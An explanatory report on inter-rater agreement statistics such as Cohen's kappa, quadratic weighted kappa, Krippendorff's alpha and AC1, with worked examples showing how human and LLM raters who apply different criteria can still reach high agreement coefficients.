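# Why agreement coefficients can hide differences in rater reasoning, for human and AI raters

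## What raters, rubrics and agreement coefficients are

An agreement coefficient is a number that summarises how closely raters' scores match. A rater is a person or program that assigns the scores, such as a teacher marking essays, a researcher sorting interview answers into categories, or a large language model (LLM) prompted to do either job. Suppose two graders both give a student essay a 4 on a six-point scale. The first gives the 4 because the argument holds together. The second mostly ignores the argument and gives the 4 because the grammar is clean. The score sheet records the two 4s but not the reasons for them, so any agreement coefficient will count them as a perfect match.

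Testing programmes report these coefficients because they need raters to be interchangeable. *Uncovering Rater's Cognitive Processing and Focus Using Think-Aloud Protocols* (Wolfe, 2005) describes the goal of large-scale essay scoring as having raters who think enough alike about good and bad writing that it does not matter who reads a given essay. Agreement coefficients test only whether the raters' scores are interchangeable.

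### From the essay to the score

Raters usually work from a rubric, a written description of what each score requires. In Wolfe's model of essay scoring, the rater reads the text and forms a mental image of it, which may already differ from another rater's. While reading, the rater notices particular features and checks them against criteria, the individual qualities being judged, such as organisation or grammar. The rater then reviews the features that stood out and picks the score that fits them best. Often, the rater then justifies the score by matching features of the essay to the wording of the rubric.

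In Wolfe's account, raters compare an essay with their own mental image of the rubric, not with the printed version. This image comes partly from training on the current project and partly from earlier experience as a writer, teacher and rater. For a narrative essay, it typically includes mechanics, organisation, storytelling devices and style, and raters may weight these differently.

The two graders in the example may have read the essay with equal care. They disagree about what counts as evidence and how much it should count, but both give the essay a 4. The coefficient is calculated only from the scores, so it leaves out any comments the graders write. An LLM rater reaches its score very differently, but it also assigns one category per item, sometimes with a written rationale that isn't used in the calculation.

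Whether raters should think alike depends on the setting. Wolfe contrasts large-scale testing, where a difference between raters counts as possible error, with local scoring, where teachers who know the students value different readings because they give a fuller picture of a student's writing. Agreement coefficients, and what they leave out, matter most in large-scale testing.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

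Percent agreement, written p_o, is the number of items on which two raters chose the same category, divided by the number of items. Take 100 essays that two raters mark as pass or fail:

| | Rater B: pass | Rater B: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: pass | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Rater A: fail | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The raters agree on 40 passes and 40 fails, so p_o = 80/100 = 0.80.

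Two raters would reach some of that agreement by chance, even without reading the essays. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, illustrate this with a task in which 95% of items belong to one category and 5% to the other. Two raters who assign the categories at random in those proportions will agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

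Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_e is the agreement to expect by chance. To get it, take each category, multiply the share of items that the first rater put there by the share that the second rater put there, and add up the products. In the table each rater passes half the essays and fails half, so p_e = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and

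κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

The raters achieved 60% of the agreement that was available beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would give. (Researchers often attach words such as "moderate" or "substantial" to these values, a habit with problems of its own.)

Very similar figures occur in practice. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of LLM raters in medical tasks, cites a study with raw agreement of 0.80 and κ = 0.59 on the same data. The review links the gap to cases where one category dominates, but in the table, two evenly used categories produce a gap of the same size.

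The calculation uses only four counts. Suppose both raters in one pair judge the essays on argument, while in another pair one rater judges argument and the other grammar. If each pair's counts are 40, 10, 10 and 40, both pairs get κ = 0.60. The correction for chance does not distinguish the pairs, because p_e is the agreement expected if raters assigned categories independently at their usual rates, and it does not account for raters who agree for different reasons.

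Kappa also requires the same two raters to score every item, because p_e is calculated from each rater's own category shares. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that evaluations of AI agents seldom meet this condition, because they rotate several LLM raters or a crowd of human raters through the items.

Comparing percent agreement with kappa can mislead when the two are calculated on different items. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 LLM raters with human preferences on MT-Bench, a collection of paired chatbot answers. The LLM rater with the highest kappa matched the human choice 84.9% of the time, with κ = 0.511, and the paper attributes the gap to chance correction. But the match rate leaves out the items that humans called ties. If both figures described the same items, expected chance agreement (p_e) would have to be about 0.69,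 whereas three evenly used categories (first answer better, second better, tie) give about 0.33. The missing ties probably account for a good part of the gap.

### Ordered scores, more raters and missing scores

Plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 6. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version that gives partial credit for near misses. The form most common in essay scoring is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. For a scale with k score points,

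QWK = 1 − (Σ w_ij O_ij) / (Σ w_ij E_ij), where w_ij = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

O_ij is the share of items that the first rater scored i and the second scored j. E_ij is the share expected by chance, again the product of the share the first rater scored i and the share the second scored j. Both sums run over all pairs of scores. On a six-point scale, a 4 against a 5 has a weight of 1/25, and a 2 against a 5 has a weight of 9/25. A pass/fail scale allows only one size of disagreement, so QWK for the table above equals kappa, 0.60.

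Krippendorff's alpha compares how much the raters actually disagree (D_o) with how much they would disagree by chance (D_e), using the formula α = 1 − D_o/D_e. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) explains that alpha handles any number of raters, several types of scale and missing scores, so it may suit the rotating designs that kappa does not fit. Alpha estimates chance disagreement from all the raters' pooled scores and adjusts for sample size. The table has 200 scores, 100 of each kind, and 20 essays on which the raters disagree, so α = 1 − (199 × 20)/(100 × 100) = 0.602. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, states that alpha equals kappa for two raters with unordered categories and no missing scores. In this example, alpha and kappa are close but not equal, and they can differ more when the raters use the categories at different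 rates.

For numerical scores, many researchers prefer the intraclass correlation (ICC), the proportion of the total variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between the works. They must decide whether to count differences in severity, a rater's tendency to score lower than others for the same work, as error. Tinsley and Weiss (1975), in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments*, show how much this decision can matter with invented ratings of ten counsellors by three raters. The raters space the counsellors identically, but their average ratings are 3, 5 and 7 on a nine-point scale. The intraclass correlation is 1.00 if the analyst ignores these differences in level and 0.18 if the analyst counts them as error. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass correlations*, distinguish six forms of the coefficient and give guidelines for choosing among them, so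 a result such as "ICC = 0.85" is hard to interpret unless the researchers report which form they used.

### Agreement, reliability, accuracy and validity

Writers on rating often use these four words interchangeably. Agreement is the narrowest and means that a particular set of raters gave the same scores to a particular set of works.

Reliability is the degree to which scores would stay the same with other raters or on another occasion. Agreement in a sample is evidence of reliability if the raters and works in the sample resemble future ones. Tinsley and Weiss use the word in a second sense, which causes confusion. They call ratings reliable when raters keep the works in the same relative positions, whatever the level of their scores. By that definition, the three raters of counsellors are perfectly reliable, although no two of them ever give a counsellor the same number. Stemler (2004),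 in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, avoids this confusion by using "consensus" when raters must give identical scores and "consistency" when each rater need only apply the scale predictably.

Accuracy is how closely a rater's scores match reference scores that there is reason to treat as correct, usually scores that experts have settled by discussion. *Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017), an editorial introducing a journal issue on the statistics of human ratings, separates methods that compare raters with one another from methods that compare them with an external standard. Both may use the same arithmetic. A kappa between an LLM rater and a human grader measures accuracy only if there are grounds for treating the human's scores as correct; otherwise the human is simply another rater, and the kappa measures only agreement.

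Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the intended interpretation and use of scores, so it depends on the construct, the quality the scores are meant to measure. If a college takes a 4 to mean "can sustain an argument", the second grader's 4s give that interpretation little support, however often they match the first grader's. When an interpretation assumes that raters apply certain criteria, the case for validity includes evidence about whether they do.

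A rater can be highly reliable and still make plainly defective judgments. Norman and his co-authors had LLM raters judge the same pairs of answers several times and in both orders. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had test-retest reliability (agreement with their own earlier verdicts) above 0.95. Yet both favoured an answer partly for its place in the prompt, choosing the first position at rates that differed from an even split by 0.192 and 0.125. Their repeatability is not very surprising, since all runs used temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output vary least. But high reliability would not rule out position bias at any setting, because a rater that always chose the first answer would repeat itself perfectly. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on LLM raters, distinguishes random error, which makes repeated scores inconsistent and so lowers reliability,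 from systematic error, which pushes scores in one direction each time and damages validity without necessarily making them less consistent.

### The assumption that agreement shows a shared view

Methodologists have long taken agreement between raters to show more than matching scores. Artstein and Poesio write that if raters produce consistently similar results, one can infer that they have "internalized a similar understanding" of the guidelines. They add that good agreement cannot ensure validity, since two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. This warning is about raters who think alike and are wrong together, so it doesn't affect the inference that raters who agree think alike.

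Stemler argues that two raters who have shown high consensus share a meaning for the rubric, so the remaining work can be split evenly between them. He advises keeping an overlap of about 30% to detect any later drift, but this overlap would not reveal two raters who had applied different criteria from the start if their scores kept matching.

Eckes writes that researchers who find high agreement or reliability usually conclude that the raters understand the work, the criteria and the score categories in much the same way, and that their ratings will therefore be accurate. He calls this assumption questionable and gives three reasons.

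One objection is that different coefficients can lead to contradictory conclusions about the same data. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2018) report in *On the usefulness of interrater reliability coefficients* that coefficients take different values on the same data. The counsellor ratings, at 1.00 or 0.18 depending on the coefficient, are an extreme case. If a finding of "high agreement" depends on which formula the analyst chooses, it is weak evidence of what raters have in mind. But this objection is to the coefficients themselves, and it would not apply where all the reasonable ones were high.

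Eckes also notes that raters can show high consensus and high consistency but low accuracy, so agreement does not show that scores are correct. This pattern does not show that the raters view the criteria differently, because raters who all misread the rubric in the same way would produce it too.

His remaining reason, the closest to the problem of the two graders, is that standard coefficients describe the group and give no diagnostic information about any individual rater. Eckes instead recommends item response models, a family of statistical models that estimate characteristics such as severity for each rater separately. These models are more useful for training or monitoring raters, but they still rely on the scores.

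None of the three reasons is evidence that raters who agree are using different criteria. Eckes's description of rating gives a stronger reason to suspect it. He writes that raters construct an evaluation from their professional experience, their understanding of the assessment, their expectations and their reading of the scale categories, rather than passively turning a performance into a score. Two graders can differ in any of these and still both give a 4, and studies of graders at work have found such differences. If each essay gets only one overall score, a severity estimate might show that the second grader marks half a point lower than the first, but not that she was marking the grammar.

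## How raters who use different criteria can get a high coefficient

An agreement coefficient depends only on the score table, which counts how many works received each pair of scores. Raters who follow quite different rules can produce the same table, so even a better formula cannot recover their criteria from it.

### Many decision processes, one coefficient

Uebersax (1987), in *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement*, made this argument about medical diagnosis. He describes clinicians by a curve that gives the probability of a positive diagnosis at each level of symptom severity. The curve and the mix of cases together determine the expected κ. They can't be inferred from κ, because many combinations lead to the same value, which he calls a "many-to-one correspondence".

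Two of his models show how much this matters. In the first, most cases are clear to every clinician, and clinicians guess on the rest. In the second, no case is clear, and each clinician has the same risk of error with every patient. Suppose that half the patients have the disorder and every clinician is right 90% of the time. In the first model, if 80% of cases are clear and clinicians flip a coin on the other 20%, two clinicians agree on all the clear cases and half of the rest, so p_o = 0.90 and κ = 0.80. In the second, two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong, so p_o = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 and κ = 0.64.

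If the risk of error is even, κ reaches 0.80 only when clinicians are right about 95% of the time. Someone who knows only that κ = 0.80 therefore can't tell whether the clinicians are wrong about one patient in ten or one in twenty. Raters who judge different qualities can produce a given table in even more ways than Uebersax's clinicians, who all judge the severity of the symptoms.

### When different criteria usually give the same verdict

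Suppose Rater A passes an essay if its argument is strong and ignores the language. Rater B passes an essay if its language is strong and ignores the argument. Each applies the rule without error to two batches of 100 essays:

| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Strong on both (A and B pass) | 46 | 25 |
| Strong on argument only (A passes) | 4 | 25 |
| Strong on language only (B passes) | 4 | 25 |
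| Weak on both (A and B fail) | 46 | 25 |
| Observed agreement | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| κ | 0.84 | 0 |

In both batches each rater passes 50 essays, so p_e = 0.50. In the first batch κ = (0.92 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.84, and in the second κ = 0, although neither rater has changed criteria.

When two raters pass the same share of essays, κ equals the correlation between their verdicts. Here one rater judges only argument and the other only language, so the κ of 0.84 is the correlation between strong argument and strong language in the first batch. It describes the students' writing and is not evidence that the raters share an understanding of what makes an essay good.

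Students who argue well often write well too, so a batch like the first is plausible. A college might get a batch more like the second after admitting more students who write in a second language. If the college had relied on the κ of 0.84 and split the marking between the two raters, as Stemler advises when consensus is high, half of the new essays would pass or fail depending on which rater read them.

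A small pilot may miss the problem. If a large pool of essays has the same mix as the first batch, a random sample of 20 has a 19% chance (0.92²⁰) of containing no essay on which the criteria conflict. Raters A and B would then agree on every essay in the pilot.

### When raters share a criterion but not a standard

A third rater, C, judges the argument just as Rater A does but sets a higher bar. C passes 30 of the 50 essays that A passes and fails all 50 that A fails. They agree on 80 essays, so p_o = 0.80. Expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.50, which gives κ = 0.60. Rater A's κ is therefore lower with C, who uses the same criterion, than the 0.84 with B, who uses a different one, and a programme that relied on the coefficient alone would retrain C and keep B.

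Maximum kappa is the highest κ that two raters could reach given how many works each passes. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) suggests reporting it next to κ. For A and C, the maximum is 0.60, the same as their κ, so their different pass rates account for all of the disagreement. But this doesn't show that they share a criterion, because a rater who chose 30 of A's 50 passes for their grammar would have produced the same table.

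A study of an AI agent for drug discovery at AstraZeneca shows a milder version of the same contrast. Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, had five experts score 30 of the agent's answers and compared the majority score with the scores of several LLM raters. On completeness, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the LLM rater they went on to use, scored seven answers lower than the majority did and matched it on the rest. In four of the seven, it withheld the top mark because a results table lacked a column. In two of those four, an expert had noted the same missing column and still called the answer complete. The expert and the model disagreed about how much the missing column mattered, and a coefficient counts this like any other disagreement.

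If two raters differ only in severity, they should still rank the works in roughly the same order. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) applied this check to two LLM raters who scored 26 research answers from 1 to 10. Their scores for whether an answer drew together at least two papers had a rank correlation of 0.81. On another criterion they showed essentially no rank agreement, and the paper concludes that the two models were not simply scoring the same quality more or less severely. That may be right, but one model gave nearly every answer from one of the two systems a score close to 10, which left little room to rank them. High rank agreement would not show that raters use the same criteria either, since Raters A and B rank the first batch in nearly the same order but share no criterion.

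### Partial credit for near misses

On ordered scales, QWK can be far higher than plain kappa. Suppose Rater A scores 100 essays from 0 to 4 and gives each score to 20 essays. Rater B scores each essay one point higher than A does, except that the 4s stay at 4. The two give identical scores to only 20 essays, the number expected by chance, so κ = 0. The average squared difference between their scores is 0.8, against 4.0 expected by chance, so QWK = 1 − 0.8/4.0 = 0.80.

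Both values are correct, because the raters almost never give the same score but rank the essays in almost the same order. If the scale has a pass mark, the κ of 0 is the more useful warning.

Partial credit can also give a rater with an irrelevant criterion a high QWK, as long as the criterion roughly tracks the scores. Suppose Rater D looks only at length and gives 1 to short essays, 2 to medium ones and 3 to long ones. If the essays to which Rater A gave 0 or 1 are all short, the 2s are medium, and the 3s and 4s are long, D matches A exactly on 60 essays and misses by one point on the other 40. Kappa is 0.50 and QWK is 0.86, higher than the 0.80 of the colleague who judged the same quality as A but one point more generously.

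Granqvist and colleagues measured how well an LLM rater matched experts on a three-level scale. Their measure gives half credit for a miss of one level and does not correct for chance, so a rater who gave every answer the middle mark would get at least 0.50 without reading any of them. On ten held-out answers, adding scored examples to the model's instructions raised the result from 0.80 to 0.86.

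In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people scored a student-policy chatbot's answers from 0 to 2. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was lower than alpha on both criteria because it counts adjacent scores as full disagreement. On correctness, the raters often split between 1 and 2. Alpha treats such a split as a small disagreement, but the scores don't show whether one rater was slightly stricter or had checked something the others had not.

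### When most works get the same score

Kappa also depends on how common each score is. Here are two tables of 100 essays, both with 90% agreement:

| Both pass | Both fail | Only the first rater passes | Only the second rater passes | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 90 | 0 | 5 | 5 | −0.05 |

The lopsided table has the same 95/5 split as Artstein and Poesio's example, so expected agreement is again 0.905, slightly more than the observed 0.90. *High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) calls this a paradox and describes a second one, which arises when raters' pass rates differ. Suppose two raters both pass 30 essays, both fail 30 and disagree on 40. If each rater passes 20 of those 40, κ is 0.20. If one rater passes all 40, κ rises to 0.31, because different pass rates lower the agreement expected by chance.

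Kowalska and colleagues show the first paradox with real data. Two examiners examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and judged whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 52 fit dogs and one unfit dog and disagreed on seven, which gives 88% agreement and κ = 0.18. When the researchers changed the agreed cases to 27 fit and 26 unfit and kept the seven disagreements, κ rose to 0.77. The results for the right eyes were nearly as lopsided as the original left-eye results, with 51 fit, six unfit and one disagreement, yet κ was 0.91. κ can be high even when the table is lopsided, but it then depends heavily on a few rare cases.

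Critics of kappa regard this as a defect. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* points out that raters may pass most works because they correctly recognise that most are good, and that kappa does not take this into account. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed a coefficient called AC1 as a more stable alternative. For two categories, it sets chance agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the raters' average pass rate. AC1 is 0.80 for the balanced table above and 0.89 for the lopsided one.

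Others defend kappa's behaviour. Uebersax, who has his own objections to kappa, expects any index that covers both positive and negative cases to depend somewhat on how common each is. Vach and Gerke, in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, argue that AC1 makes a conceptually different comparison and responds to prevalence in a completely different way. The two tables show this difference, with AC1 rising where κ falls sharply.

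Kappa is better than AC1 for detecting different criteria. Suppose that in the lopsided table one rater fails five essays for weak arguments and the other fails five different essays for bad grammar, so they never agree on a failing essay. The κ of −0.05 is some indication of this, but the AC1 of 0.89 hides it. However, two raters who shared a criterion and each made five careless mistakes would produce the same table, so a low κ is a reason to look at the failed essays but doesn't prove that the raters reasoned differently.

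*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the counts can add. Three LLMs labeled chatbot answers to mental health questions. One label, "Resource", marked answers that suggested laboratory tests or a specialist. Llama and OLMo agreed on 97.58% of answers with κ = 0.000, and OLMo and Qwen agreed on 96.24% with κ = 0.375. The researchers conclude that the models do not agree on which answers belong in this rare category.

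A rater who gives every item the same label always has a κ of 0 with a rater who varies. The published numbers are consistent with Llama almost never using the "Resource" label. In that case, OLMo used it for about 2.4% of answers, Qwen used it for about 3.8%, and both used it for about 1.2%. The numbers are also consistent with Llama applying another label, for advice to manage symptoms at home, to almost every answer. Llama and OLMo agreed on only 31.08% of answers for that label, and κ was again 0.000. Percent agreement with a rater who gave almost every answer the same label thus ranged from 31% to 98%, while κ stayed at 0.

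Granqvist and colleagues, by contrast, attribute their low kappas on relevance and structural clarity mainly to imbalanced labels, not to disagreement, because the experts' majority vote contained no negative examples. Both interpretations can be right for their own data, and readers need the full table to judge between them.

*Toward Scalable Assessment of Undergraduate Reflective Practice* (Webb, McColley et al., 2026) recommends discussing coders' reasons and calculating several coefficients, because each coefficient makes different assumptions about prevalence and rater behaviour. Comparing coefficients helps to show when most items fall into one category. It would not show that Raters A and B use different criteria, because their kappa, alpha and AC1 in the first batch are all 0.84.

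### Totals that hide opposite scores

With many rubrics, raters score each criterion separately and the scores are then added up. If one rater gives an essay 5 for content and 2 for language, and another gives it 2 for content and 5 for language, both totals are 7. In a coefficient calculated from totals, this essay counts as perfect agreement, even though the raters disagree by three points on each criterion and would give the student opposite advice.

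Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, report agreement on both criteria and totals for German students who researched a question online and wrote a response. One task asked for arguments for and against using personalised nudges to save energy. Two or three trained raters scored each of the 122 responses, with these results:

| What the raters scored | Krippendorff's alpha |
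|---|---|
| Reaches a clear conclusion | 0.035 |
| Contains coherent economic argumentation | 0.173 |
| Coherence of the response | 0.302 |
| Number of arguments | 0.311 |
| Gives arguments for and against | 0.404 |
| Refers to the problem | 0.648 |
| Total score | 0.653 |

The raters' agreement on whether a response reached a conclusion was barely above chance. The researchers attribute this mainly to one rater and suspect a misunderstanding of what counts as a conclusion. Yet agreement on the total score was higher than on any criterion in the table. The researchers say the total can compensate for differences in how raters understand and apply the criteria.

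Ordinary averaging could produce much the same result. If a rater's errors on different criteria are independent, some of them cancel in the total. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates this effect. When k criteria measure the same quality and each has reliability r, their total has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). The six criteria in the table have an average alpha of 0.31, which would give a total reliability of about 0.73. This estimate is rough, because the criteria differ in scale and probably in what they measure. The figures show that a rater can depart from the others on one criterion with little effect on agreement about the total. They do not show that raters' different readings offset one another, because the estimate from averaging alone already exceeds the observed 0.653.

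A scoring rule may also have contributed to the high alpha. When a rater judged that a student had not seriously attempted the task, every other criterion automatically received the lowest value. Raters mostly agreed on which responses these were, and a small group of matching zeros can raise alpha for the whole set.

The researchers also replaced one human rater at a time with an LLM and counted a success if alpha did not fall. The best combination of model and prompt succeeded on 91 of 103 criteria across eight tasks, although only 14.6% of all the combinations tested succeeded in the main comparison. They note that low human agreement is easier to match. If alpha stayed at 0.035 after a replacement, we would learn very little about how the model identifies a conclusion.

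### Pooling criteria and easy items

Analysts can also put the scores for all criteria into one long list and calculate a single coefficient. Suppose two raters judge 100 essays on spelling and on argument:

| | Both pass | Both fail | Only one rater passes | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 81 | 1 | 9 each | 0 |
| Argument | 1 | 81 | 9 each | 0 |
| Pooled | 82 | 82 | 18 each | 0.64 |

On each criterion, the raters agree about which essays deserve to pass no more than chance would predict. Their pooled κ is still 0.64 because they agree that spelling is usually good and argument is usually weak.

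The drug-discovery study has the same pattern in a weaker form. Granqvist and colleagues found a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54 among the five experts when they pooled all four criteria. Kappa was 0.63 for completeness, but between 0.12 and 0.27 for relevance, structural clarity and keeping to the agent's intended scope. The average of the four is only about 0.3. They explain that differences between the criteria contribute to the pooled figure, and they advise interpreting agreement one criterion at a time. On scope, the number of answers that an expert marked "Below Target" ranged from 1 to 13 out of 30, a spread that the pooled figure doesn't show. The researchers attribute it to different interpretations of the rubric.

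An overall coefficient for agreement between human and LLM raters can also hide wide variation between criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three LLM raters with a human consensus on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Overall κ ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, while κ for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

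Pooling different kinds of work has the same effect as pooling criteria. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, describes four people who rated how well a computer character's replies fitted a conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.786 overall and 0.794 for direct answers, but 0.097 for evasive replies, which made up about half the data. The raters agreed that evasive replies were generally poor, but not on which were better. Artstein compares this to guessing the weights of elephants and mice. Two people who cannot tell which mice or which elephants are heavier than others of their kind will still agree almost perfectly across the mixed group.

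Easy items have the same effect. In the second batch above, Raters A and B had a κ of 0. Adding 100 essays, half strong in both argument and language and half weak in both, raises κ to 0.50. Adding 300 such essays instead raises it to 0.75. Because human consensus varies widely from item to item, *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) compares LLM and human raters separately at high, partial and low levels of consensus.

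Artstein recommends reporting agreement for each homogeneous part of the data as well as for the whole. This works when the analyst knows how to divide the data. In the first batch, κ is 1 for the 92 essays on which argument and language match and −1 for the eight on which they conflict. To divide the essays this way, someone has to judge argument and language separately, or write essays in which one is strong and the other weak. The pass and fail marks show which eight essays the raters disagreed on, but two raters who shared a criterion and each made a few mistakes could have produced the same marks.

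## What "substantial agreement" means and why it is not validity

Most readers of a rating study never see the score table. They see a coefficient and a label, such as "κ = 0.65, substantial agreement". The usual source of the label is a statistics paper that used the diagnosis of multiple sclerosis as its example. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, assigned these labels to ranges of kappa:

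| Kappa | Strength of agreement |
|---|---|
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight |
| Below 0.00 | Poor |

Landis and Koch labeled ranges of κ to keep their vocabulary consistent. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example. In it, two neurologists, one from Winnipeg and one from New Orleans, each sorted the records of 149 Winnipeg patients and 69 New Orleans patients into four classes: certain, probable, possible, and doubtful or no multiple sclerosis. They chose the same class for 43% of the Winnipeg patients (κ = 0.21) and 48% of the New Orleans patients (κ = 0.30). Landis and Koch compared the neurologists only with each other, so even a κ of 1 would not have shown which patients had the disease.

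Later writers have often misattributed the labels. McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, credits them to Cohen. Liu, Brew and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items*, attribute "good" and "very good" to Landis and Koch, but these come from a version of the scale that Altman published in 1991, as the side-by-side comparison in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* shows. A study of child care centres, *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment*, calls the ranges completely arbitrary and then applies them to its own results.

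### One label for very different data

Raters can reach the same κ with very different rates of matching scores. Rearranging the formula gives p_o = p_e + κ(1 − p_e). If two raters use five categories equally often, their expected agreement is 0.20, and they reach κ = 0.65, which counts as "substantial", by matching on 72% of items. To reach the same κ, they need to match on 82.5% of items with two evenly used categories and about 97% with a 95/5 split.

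When a category is rare, the label for a kappa value can suggest poor agreement even though raters almost always agree. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters had 97% agreement on one item, but the kappa was 0.027, which counts as "no agreement" on the study's scale.

The label can also change when the analyst merges categories or gives credit for near misses, even if no rater changes a judgment. The table below shows this for the 69 New Orleans patients. Landis and Koch reported the values for exact matches, the split between "probable" and "possible", and adjacent classes. The other three follow from their published counts.

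| How the analyst counts the diagnoses | κ | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Four classes, exact matches only | 0.30 | Fair |
| Two classes: certain or probable, against the rest | 0.39 | Fair |
| Two classes: certain, against the rest | 0.45 | Moderate |
| Two classes: doubtful or no disease, against the rest | 0.61 | Substantial |
| Four classes, quadratic weights | 0.63 | Substantial |
| Four classes, adjacent classes count as matches | 0.79 | Substantial |

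Much of the disagreement came from 13 patients whom the Winnipeg neurologist called "probable" and the New Orleans neurologist called "possible". Combining these two classes, or treating the difference between them as small, raises κ. Whether that is appropriate depends on how the diagnoses will be used. A doctor who starts treatment at "probable" needs to know about those 13 patients, but a researcher who only wants to exclude people without the disease may not.

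A single label also hides sampling error. If two raters each use two categories equally often and match on 33 of 40 items, κ is 0.65. With the standard error formula McHugh gives, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.41 to 0.89, which runs from the bottom of "moderate" into "almost perfect".

### Rival cut-offs

Krippendorff set stricter limits for alpha. In a 2004 passage quoted in Statistics How To's *Krippendorff’s Alpha Reliability Estimate*, he writes that researchers customarily require at least 0.800, and that 0.667 is the lowest conceivable limit when tentative conclusions are still acceptable. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide for users of a text-coding program, repeats both figures from his 2019 edition and adds that the right cut-off depends on how valid the results need to be.

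The 0.8 threshold has a more specific origin than Landis and Koch's ranges. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace it to Krippendorff's 1980 observation about content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. He found that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when the coding had a reliability below 0.8. This is a reason to want at least 0.8 when correlating two such variables, provided that the coders' disagreements are random. Computational linguists later applied the figure to kappa and to data used for quite different purposes.

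McHugh objects that Landis and Koch's scale allows very little agreement to be called "substantial". She considers any kappa below 0.60 inadequate. *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* reproduces her own scale, which labels kappa "minimal" from 0.21 to 0.39, "weak" from 0.40 to 0.59, "moderate" from 0.60 to 0.79, "strong" from 0.80 to 0.90, and "almost perfect" above 0.90.

A clinical laboratory may well need a higher standard than a classroom, but McHugh's argument for her scale is weak. She warns that 61% agreement would leave almost 40% of the data faulty, which treats a kappa of 0.61 as if it were a percentage of matching scores. The two raters in this report's first example had a kappa of 0.60 and matched on 80 of 100 essays. She also writes that percent agreement is "directly interpreted as the percent of data that are correct". That would be true only if raters were always right when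 they agreed, but two raters can easily make the same mistake.

In automated essay scoring, the usual cut-off is a QWK of 0.70 between machine and human scores. It comes from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, explain the logic. The square of 0.70 is 0.49, so roughly half the variance in scores is due to the scoring model and the rest to error. Two other rules usually accompany it:

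- Machine–human agreement should be less than 0.10 below the agreement between two humans.
- The average machine and human scores should differ by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

The squaring argument applies to correlations, and QWK is close to the correlation only when both sets of scores have similar averages and spreads. Even then, the model accounts for half of the variation in human scores, which may not be half of the variation in writing ability. Casabianca and colleagues also describe an item that met the usual standards, with a QWK of 0.86 and almost no difference in averages, but whose machine scores predicted human true scores poorly. A response's true score is the average it would get from a large number of human raters. The machine scores reduced the squared prediction error by only 25% compared with predicting the average score for every response.

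A coefficient of 0.65 gets a different verdict under almost every scheme:

| Scheme | Verdict on 0.65 |
|---|---|
| Landis and Koch, for kappa | Substantial |
| Altman, for kappa | Good |
| McHugh, for kappa | Moderate |
| Krippendorff, for alpha | Too low even for tentative conclusions |
| Williamson, Xi and Breyer, for QWK | Below the minimum |

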